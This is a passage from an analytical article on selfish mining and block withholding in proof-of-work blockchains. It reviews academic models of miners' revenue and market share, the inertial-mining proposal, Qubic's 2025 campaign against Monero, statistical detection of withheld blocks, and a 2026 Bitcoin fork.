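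Some strategies leave no orphans to count. Sarenche, Nikova and Preneel (2025), in *Mining Power Destruction Attacks in the Presence of Petty-Compliant Mining Pools*, give coin switching and idling as examples, and add a *distraction attack*. The attacker publishes an easier puzzle on another platform and pays pools to solve it, for less than the value of a block reward. The pools stop mining Bitcoin for a while, and the difficulty falls. The paper also describes a bribery attack, where the attacker pays pools to orphan other miners' blocks. Counting orphans would make the bribery attack unprofitable because its orphans are visible, but it would not help against block withholding in pools, which leaves no visible orphans.

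### Would honest miners leave first?

Doger and Ulukus object that the proof ignores that miners in an open market can leave if they lose money. In the example with orphans counted, the attacker loses 15% of its revenue, but the honest miners lose 39%. If everyone's costs are 70% of normal income, the attack halves the attacker's profit and leaves the honest miners with a loss. Some of them would stop mining, and the attacker's share of the hash power would rise.

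Few honest machines would have to leave for the attack to become profitable. Once the difficulty has adjusted to the smaller network, the attacker's machines find more blocks than before. By Eyal and Sirer's formulas, the attacker's revenue returns to 0.4 blocks per ten minutes when one in six honest machines has left, which raises its share of hash power to about 44%. If the honest miners were only just breaking even before the attack, total hash power would have to fall by 39% to restore their income per machine, and the attacker would then have two thirds of the remaining machines.

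This does not contradict Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's theorem, which assumes constant hash power. At any given level of hash power, the attacker would still earn more by mining honestly. The attack resembles predatory pricing, in which a firm accepts losses to drive out its competitors. If the attacker goes back to honest mining, it keeps its gain only until other miners return. Miners that have only switched off their machines can return quickly, and if a miner goes bankrupt, somebody else may buy its machines.

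Doger and Ulukus consider an attacker that never goes back to honest mining. They argue that in the long run either the honest miners leave and the coin fails, or its price and the cost of mining change until honest mining pays for itself again. To compare strategies in the second case, they define a miner's *efficiency* as its revenue divided by its costs:

efficiency = (share of rewards / share of active hash power) × (total rewards / total costs).

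They assume that market forces keep the honest miners' efficiency at 1. Dividing the attacker's efficiency by theirs removes the totals and leaves

attacker's efficiency = [G/α] / [(1 − G)/(1 − α)].

In the example this is 1.21/0.86 = 1.41, so the attacker earns 41% more than the honest miners for the same costs. The difficulty does not appear in the formula, so counting orphans makes no difference to the result. For a selfish miner, maximising efficiency is the same as maximising market share. (The two objectives differ in attacks on pools, where honest miners inside and outside the pool lose or gain by different amounts.)

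The table gives the efficiency of several strategies by Doger and Ulukus's formulas, for α = 0.4 and γ = 0.

| Strategy | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Honest mining | 1.00 |
| Switching between Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash | 1.11 |
| Intermittent selfish mining, ordinary or smart | 1.19 |
| Selfish mining | 1.41 |

Switching coins has an efficiency above 1 for a miner of any size, and at γ = 0 it beats selfish mining for miners with less than 35.5% of the hash power.

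The measure's weak point is that α is the attacker's share of hash power after the market has settled. Doger and Ulukus say that finding this share would require a model of the wider economy, and they assume that it exists and is below one half. For the attacker in the example, no such share exists if honest miners have no profit margin and the coin's price stays fixed, because honest miners keep leaving until the attacker has a majority. The measure also leaves out what the attacker loses before the market settles. It gives good reason to think that honest miners' losses matter, but it doesn't show that an attacker would find the attack worth starting.

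### Inertial mining

Mueller-Frank and colleagues call their alternative *inertial mining*. Miners publish every block at once, as in honest mining. While there is a single public chain, they extend it. If there are several, they switch to the longest only if it is at least I blocks longer than any other, and otherwise stay on their current branch. If that branch has just split in two, a public random draw picks the same side for everyone. Nobody can know its outcome when publishing a block.

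Miners could adopt this rule without changing which blocks are valid, whereas counting orphans would change the difficulty, which every node checks. Mueller-Frank and colleagues note that earlier repairs, such as Heilman's 2014 proposal to break ties using unforgeable timestamps, also required changes to the protocol or the blockchain's design. But miners would have to adopt inertial mining together, because a miner that stayed on a branch after everyone else had left it would lose its blocks.

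If every miner has less than half of the hash power, inertial mining is provably an equilibrium for a large enough I. A miner with half or more would eventually build a lead of any size, so no value of I would stop it.

Suppose the miner with α = 0.4 hides a block and an honest miner finds the next one. The selfish miner then publishes its block, and the random draw orphans one of the two with equal probability. A longer hidden chain would not help unless it led by I blocks. A miner's market share rises only if its fraction of the orphans is smaller than its share of the hash power, so a miner with less than half the hash power cannot gain in this way. If the miner in the example hides each new block for one turn, its market share falls to 0.379.

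### Why no deviation raises market share

The proof has to cover every possible strategy, so Mueller-Frank and colleagues give each of the deviating miner's blocks a score. A block scores 1 − α if the chain accepts it, plus α for every honest block it displaces. Over n turns, the miner finds about αn blocks. If no block can expect to score more than 1 − α, then

(1 − α)L + αK ≤ α(1 − α)n,

where L is the number of the miner's accepted blocks and K the number of honest blocks it displaces. The honest miners' accepted blocks number H = (1 − α)n − K. Substituting this gives (1 − α)L ≤ αH, which means that the miner's market share, L/(L + H), is at most α.

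It remains to show that no block can expect to score more than 1 − α. A block that the miner publishes at once scores at most that. If the miner hides it, there are two possibilities for the next turn. With probability α the miner finds another block and can still publish both safely, so the hidden block scores 1 − α. With probability 1 − α somebody else finds a block, and the draw gives the hidden block an even chance of scoring 1, because it would be accepted and would displace one honest block. The expected score is

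(1 − α)(½ + α),

which is lower than 1 − α by (1 − α)(½ − α).

A block that loses the draw can still win if its branch later gets I blocks ahead. The probability that a miner ever gains I blocks on the others is (α/(1 − α))^I, which is negligible when I is large. Nakamoto used the same formula for a miner trying to catch up.

A long hidden branch can displace many honest blocks at once, so the proof also has to divide the credit for them among the branch's blocks. It normally assigns each displaced block to the miner's block at the same height. If that height is more than a fixed number of blocks above the start of the branch, the credit goes to the branch's first block instead. Branches that long are so rare that this adds almost nothing to the first block's expected score.

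The required lead I grows with the largest miner's share α because, as α approaches one half, the shortfall (1 − α)(½ − α) shrinks to zero and the miner becomes more likely to gain I blocks on the others. Mueller-Frank and colleagues do not calculate I, but they conjecture that a practical value is enough unless α is extremely close to one half. As a rough guide, the table gives the smallest I for which the probability of ever gaining I blocks is below the shortfall. The proof would need a larger value.

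| Largest miner's hash power | Shortfall from hiding a block | Rough value of I |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.188 | 2 |
| 35% | 0.098 | 4 |
| 40% | 0.060 | 7 |
| 45% | 0.028 | 18 |
| 49% | 0.005 | 132 |

### From market share to revenue

The theorem is about market share, but with equal rewards and constant hash power it also implies that long-run revenue per unit of time cannot exceed G/T. No strategy beats honest mining before the difficulty adjusts. A miner that keeps to one deviation therefore has no expected gain over honest mining at the end of any epoch, whether or not the difficulty formula counts orphans. A limit on revenue does not imply a limit on share, since counting orphans limits revenue but still allows share to rise.

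The open-market objection is also weaker here, because Doger and Ulukus's efficiency cannot exceed 1 when G is at most α. In the example, when the deviating miner hides blocks, it loses 21% of the blocks it finds and the other miners lose 14% of theirs, so the deviating miner would come under financial pressure first.

However, neither change is enough if miners can move their hash power. A miner that switches coins or idles its machines causes no forks, so inertial mining has no effect on it.

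Unequal rewards weaken the result too. Suppose that a miner finds a block seconds after the previous one, so that it pays the subsidy C but almost no fees. If the miner hides it and wins the draw, the fees F in the displaced honest block become available again, and the miner collects them with probability α. Once the difficulty has adjusted, hiding such a block pays if

α > C / (2C + F),

however large I is. Without fees the threshold is 50%, and at the level of fees in November 2026 it is 49.8%. It drops to a third if fees match the subsidy, and to zero if only fees remain. The gains would be small, since few blocks arrive so soon after another, but inertial mining would no longer be an equilibrium.

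### Accidental forks

In Mueller-Frank and colleagues' model, all miners see the same public blocks at the start of every turn, so accidental forks cannot happen. Real networks do have accidental forks, and under the longest-chain rule the next block usually settles them. Under inertial mining, each group of miners would instead stay on its own branch until one branch was I blocks ahead.

If the two groups have equal hash power, the gap between the branches is a random walk, which takes I² turns on average to reach I. That is 49 turns, or about eight hours, with I = 7, and more than two days with I = 18. Until the fork ended, users would not know which payments would stand, and all the blocks on the losing branch would then be orphaned. The two-block fork of March 2026 ended as soon as Foundry's branch was one block ahead, but with I = 7 it could have gone on for hours.

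A network split would be less of a problem if it were long and uneven. If 60% of the hash power is on one side for a day, that side's branch ends up about 29 blocks longer, and miners on the other side would switch to it as soon as the connection returned. Forks left by short or evenly balanced splits would last longest. A large I therefore protects against a large miner but slows recovery from accidental forks. A practical version of the rule would need a way to settle these forks quickly without giving a deviating miner more chances to win them.

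## What do real miners seem to maximise?

Whether a repair such as counting orphans would deter real miners depends on whether they want revenue or market share. Which they want is mostly an empirical question, though there is also a theoretical argument that a miner may value its share for its own sake.

### Gaining on rivals at a cost

Cheung, Leonardos and colleagues (2021), in *From Griefing to Stability in Blockchain Mining Economies*, study miners that choose how many machines to run. A miner with hash power x pays a cost of c per unit, and all miners together run X. If the total reward per period is 1, the miner's profit is

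x/X − cx.

Since the total reward is fixed, this is long-run profit per unit of time. In equilibrium, as Fiat and colleagues also found, ten miners with equal costs each make a profit of 1% of all rewards. If one of them then adds 10% more machines, its share of the blocks rises from 10% to 10.9% and its profit falls by 0.9%, but each rival's profit falls by 9.9%.

The expanding miner had already chosen the size that suits it best, so a small change hardly affects its own profit. Every extra machine does dilute its rivals' rewards, though. Cheung and colleagues call this *griefing* and measure it by the *griefing factor*, the total loss of the other miners divided by the deviating miner's own loss. If one of n miners adds Δ to its equilibrium hash power, the factor is

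(n − 1) / (Δ × the sum of all miners' unit costs).

The factor is 100 in the example. It grows without limit as Δ shrinks, even though the harm approaches zero. Cheung and colleagues acknowledge this as a flaw in the measure.

They infer that expanding in this way improves a miner's chances of long-term survival. The expansion can be profitable only if rivals leave, because the profit formula already includes the difficulty adjustment, so no later gain makes up for the loss. A miner makes money as long as X is below 1/c. With equal costs, the expanding miner would have to more than double its machines to bring the others down to zero profit, at which point its own profit would also be zero. A miner with lower costs than its rivals can push them into loss and still make money. The incentive disappears if every miner is too small to affect X.

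Profit margins would be thin whether miners maximised their own profit or cared only about doing better than each other. With 35 equal miners, about the number Barucca and colleagues counted, costs would use up 97% of all rewards in the first case and 100% in the second. Nobody knows miners' costs precisely enough to tell the two apart.

### Why mining concentrates anyway

A few large miners can dominate even if none of them cares about its share. Arnosti and Weinberg (2018) prove this in *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly* with the same profit formula. One more unit of hash power earns 1/X, but it also lowers the earnings of the machines the miner already has, so the net gain is (1 − share)/X. The miner expands until this equals its unit cost c, which gives

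share = 1 − cX.

An active miner's cost is below 1/X, so a rival whose costs are 20% lower must have at least 20% of all hash power. By the same formula, a miner takes part only if the percentages by which its rivals' costs are lower than its own add up to less than 100. A miner facing three rivals with costs 20% lower and five with costs 10% lower will not mine, because those percentages add up to 110.

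Economies of scale have a similar effect. If rewards are proportional to hash power raised to a power p greater than 1, every active miner has a share of at least 1 − 1/p. With p = 100/99, at most 100 miners can be active, even if their costs are identical. Arnosti and Weinberg suggest that these economies could come from cheaper cooling or strategies such as selfish mining. Another possible source is the time blocks take to spread, since a larger miner has less rival hash power that could find a competing block during the delay. Bitcoin Optech (2025) reports that Antoine Poinsot has modelled how this delay affects revenue at different levels of hash power.

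When Arnosti and Weinberg wrote their paper, four pools found more than half of Bitcoin's blocks. We can infer little from this about what the pools' managers wanted, because in their model a few miners end up doing most of the mining although every miner maximises profit.

### Qubic's campaign against Monero

The best-documented case of block withholding is Qubic's campaign against Monero, which began in August 2025. Qubic, a blockchain network that uses its members' machines for outside computations, advertised the campaign as a "51% takeover" and a demonstration of selfish mining. In *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, Suhyeon Lee and Hyeongyeong Kim reconstruct the campaign up to mid-October.

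Monero hides who receives a block's reward, so Lee and Kim had to work out which blocks were Qubic's. They collected blocks from their own Monero node and from public ones, and found that Qubic's blocks had a recognisable pattern in a field that miners fill in freely. Members of the Monero community had separately gathered blocks by watching Qubic's network traffic. Their records included 12,989 of the 13,000 blocks that Lee and Kim had identified by the pattern. Qubic later published the keys that reveal the recipient, which allowed a further check. In the end, Lee and Kim attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic.

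Outsiders could not see directly when Qubic was hiding blocks, so Lee and Kim looked for stretches of at least four hours with two or more orphans in every hour, and joined stretches separated by short gaps. This gave ten periods, about 430 hours in total. Timestamps support the interpretation that Qubic withheld blocks during these periods. When one of its blocks competed with another at the same height, the Qubic block's timestamp was usually earlier than or close to the rival's, but the block tended to reach other nodes later.

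Qubic found 23.4% of all blocks over the whole campaign and 28.3% in the ten periods. Its share approached or passed 50% in a few individual hours but never over a full day.

Its strategy varied. In some periods it mostly behaved like an ordinary selfish miner. In the longest, it often published its whole branch while still two blocks ahead. Lee and Kim model this as a *conservative* strategy, which differs from selfish mining only at a lead of 3. If an honest miner finds a block at that point, the attacker publishes all three hidden blocks instead of continuing to hide two. They derive its market share, which can be written as

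G = α[α(4 − 9α + 3α²) + γ(1 − α)²(1 − 2α)] / [1 − α − 2α² + α³ − α⁴].

The conservative miner uses three blocks to displace one, whereas a selfish miner would have withheld two of them to displace more. With γ = 0, the conservative miner needs about 35.7% of the hash power to gain share, compared with 33.3% for selfish mining. Lee and Kim estimate that γ was close to zero because Qubic's blocks arrived late. With 28.3% of the hash power, Qubic should then have had a share of 24.6% under selfish mining and 23.7% under the conservative strategy. Its actual share was 25.8%, partly because it won more ties than expected in eight of the ten periods.

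The table compares the two payoffs with Qubic's hash power. The last column gives Qubic's accepted blocks as a percentage of the blocks Monero should have produced in the same period at its target rate, so it measures revenue per unit of time.

| Period | Hash power share | Market share | Revenue per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (19 hours) | 35.3% | 38.0% | 33.9% |
| Third (11 hours) | 33.8% | 35.9% | 35.5% |
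| Eighth (10 days) | 26.1% | 22.9% | 22.6% |
| All ten periods | 28.3% | 25.8% | 25.1% |
| Whole campaign | 23.4% | 22.4% | 22.4% |

In the first period, Qubic's market share was above its hash power share, but its revenue was below it. Overall, it did worse on both measures than it would have by mining honestly. Over the ten periods, it lost about 25% of its own blocks while the other miners lost about 15% of theirs, whereas a selfish miner needs to lose a smaller share than the others do.

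Monero's difficulty rule could still have helped a selfish miner. Because the rule uses a sliding window, the difficulty starts to fall as soon as orphans slow the chain, and it stays low for a while after the attack stops because the slow blocks are still in the window. A miner can therefore practise intermittent selfish mining over hours instead of weeks.

Lee and Kim estimated this effect by replaying the difficulty rule as if the chain had kept its normal pace during the ten periods. By this estimate, the lower difficulty brought Qubic 462 extra blocks in the gaps after the periods, slightly more than the 411 it had fallen short by during them, so it roughly broke even. Compared with honest mining at Monero's target rate, however, Qubic earned 460 fewer blocks over the periods and gaps together, a loss of 4.0%. The two comparisons differ because the replayed chain would have run below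 the target rate in the gaps, presumably because hash power had just left.

### What Qubic gained elsewhere

Qubic had a possible source of income outside Monero. It reported selling the coins it mined and using the money to buy back and destroy its own token, QUBIC, and to pay its miners bonuses. Publicity or a higher token price could have been worth more than the lost blocks. But the price of QUBIC fell by 43% between 1 August and 17 October. Lee and Kim point out that it is impossible to tell from prices alone whether the attention was worth it, and nobody has established what the organisers themselves earned.

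Another possible motive is a *Goldfinger attack*, a term from Kroll, Davey and Felten, in which the attacker profits from damage to the currency itself. Monero's price ended the campaign only 1.0% below where it began, so a bet on its collapse would have failed.

Neither market share nor mining revenue explains Qubic's conduct. With less than a third of the hash power and γ near zero, honest mining was best on both measures, and the conservative strategy should have made the results worse. Qubic also mistakenly mined two competing blocks on the same predecessor at eleven heights, wasting its own work. The aim may have been publicity, as the "takeover" announcement suggests. The owners of the machines may simply have wanted the highest hourly pay, since they could join whichever pool paid the most, including bonuses.

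### Looking for hidden blocks in the record

Qubic announced what it was doing, but most withholding miners would not. In *Statistical detection of selfish mining in proof-of-work blockchain systems*, Li, Campajola and Tessone (2024) look for traces of selfish mining in the accepted chain. A selfish miner publishes its blocks in batches, so its blocks should follow one another more often than chance predicts. If every miner is honest and has constant hash power, a miner with share h finds both blocks in any neighbouring pair with probability h². Among 5,000 blocks, a miner with 30% of the hash power should have about 450 such pairs, and more than 491 would be suspicious at the 5% level.

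Li and colleagues applied the test to Bitcoin, Litecoin, Ethereum, Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash from each coin's launch to the end of 2020, in windows of about 5,000 blocks, and corrected for the large number of tests. They found many abnormal miners in Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash, and fewer in Ethereum. About half of Monacoin's miners failed the test in every period they were active. A selfish mining attack on Monacoin was reported in May 2018, with damage of about $90,000, but the number of abnormal miners peaked in June and July.

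The same test, applied to pairs of miners, flagged possible cartels, in which two miners share news of blocks before publishing them. It flagged two such pairs in Bitcoin and one in Litecoin. In Bitcoin Cash, it linked each of the four largest pools to the other three.

Li and colleagues caution that slow communication can also produce runs of blocks, although a simulation of network delays predicted far fewer abnormal miners than they found. Their assumption that hash power is constant is a more serious problem. An honest miner with 50% of the hash power for half of a window and 10% for the other half would average 30%, but it should find about 650 pairs, far above the cutoff. Bitcoin Cash had such swings, and the number of abnormal miners there was especially high in November 2018, during the contest between its rival factions. The test cannot distinguish hidden blocks from these swings,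 so the Bitcoin Cash result is weak evidence of selfish mining. The Monacoin result is stronger because a reported attack supports it.

The test can also miss an attack. *Profitable Manipulations of Cryptographic Self-Selection are Statistically Detectable* (2024) cites a proof that a miner with 38.2% of the hash power has a profitable selfish mining strategy that no statistical test of the blockchain can detect.

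### Suspicious forks in Bitcoin

The two-block fork of March 2026 is the recent Bitcoin event that looks most like withholding. Blockchain.News' *Selfish Mining Evidence Emerges in Bitcoin Block 941,883* reports that BitMEX Research suspected selfish mining because Foundry's second and third blocks appeared at almost the same moment. One contributor to the discussion that b10c started called this selfish mining by definition, whether or not Foundry had intended it.

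The arrival times are less damning for the first block. A monitoring node run by Matthias Grundmann received an announcement of AntPool's block at 15:49:53 and of Foundry's rival block three seconds later. Only 36 of the node's peers announced Foundry's block, compared with 9,914 for AntPool's, but nodes normally pass on only the chain they are following, so a block that arrives second spreads poorly anyway. The second block's delay is harder to explain. Foundry gave it a timestamp of 15:51:25, but no node reported in the discussion received an announcement of it until 15:55:01, just after the third block's.

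Foundry had little reason to hide the second block, though. According to its timestamps, both of its blocks came a few seconds after their rivals, so it never had a lead to protect and only had to keep extending its own branch. Publishing the second block at once would have created another tie, in which the other miners would have stayed with the block they received first. Hiding it could not have produced a better result, and would have produced a worse one if any of those miners had been willing to switch.

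BingX's *Researcher Says Bitcoin's Two-Block Reorg at Height 941880 Was Not Selfish Mining* reports the argument that Foundry's two blocks contained only 0.025 bitcoins in fees. The blocks also paid 6.25 bitcoins of subsidy, so the low fees are irrelevant.

Other cases give weaker grounds for suspicion. *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* (b10c, 2025) concludes that a software bug probably caused the invalid work orders from AntPool and related pools. *OpenSats Work-Log 10* (b10c) notes forks at two successive heights in May 2026 but does not attribute them to an attack.

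Observers also miss many orphaned blocks. Some miners use their Bitcoin work to secure other coins at the same time, and those coins' blockchains keep evidence of the Bitcoin blocks. *Introducing the merge mining monitor* (2026) describes a tool that uses this evidence, which has helped to recover over 2,200 orphaned Bitcoin blocks dating back to 2011. Many of them left no lasting trace on Bitcoin's own network.

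### Why the attack is rare in Bitcoin

The simplest explanation is that Bitcoin's pools have been too small to gain from selfish mining. At γ = 0, a pool needs more than a third of the hash power for selfish mining to increase either its share or its revenue, and Foundry has about a quarter. Qubic's experience suggests that γ can be close to zero in practice, even for an attacker that tries to win ties. If so, honest mining is best for Foundry whether it wants share or revenue, so we can't infer which it prefers from the fact that it mines honestly. Even a pool slightly above the threshold would have to wait a long time before selfish mining became more profitable than honest mining.

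The risk of exposure may deter larger pools from withholding blocks. A pool has to tell its members which block to build on, so anyone who joins can see whether it is extending a block that nobody else has. Monero's supporters used these messages to reconstruct Qubic's hidden blocks and tried to publish them early. Qubic responded by encrypting its messages and later left transactions out of the work it sent to members, which made the blocks impossible to rebuild in time. A pool whose members can leave within minutes might lose some of them if it were this secretive.

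Miners may also fear that an attack would lower the price of the coin. With α = 0.4 and γ = 0, selfish mining eventually raises income in bitcoins by 21%, so a lasting 17% fall in price would cancel the gain. With α = 0.35, a 5% fall is enough. Miners whose machines are useful only for Bitcoin and similar coins would lose income for years after such a fall. Monero's puzzle, however, suits ordinary processors, which Qubic's members could put to other uses.

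The evidence that prices would fall is mixed. Bitcoin lost a quarter of its value during the fork of March 2013, but Monero's price barely changed over Qubic's campaign. Bitcoin's price rose by 3.9% over a day around the fork of March 2026, according to ForkLog. Investors may not have seen either recent episode as a threat to the currency, and a pool with 40% that openly attacked Bitcoin might alarm them far more. A miner that holds back for fear of a price fall cares about its long-run income in money, because a lower price would leave its market share unchanged.
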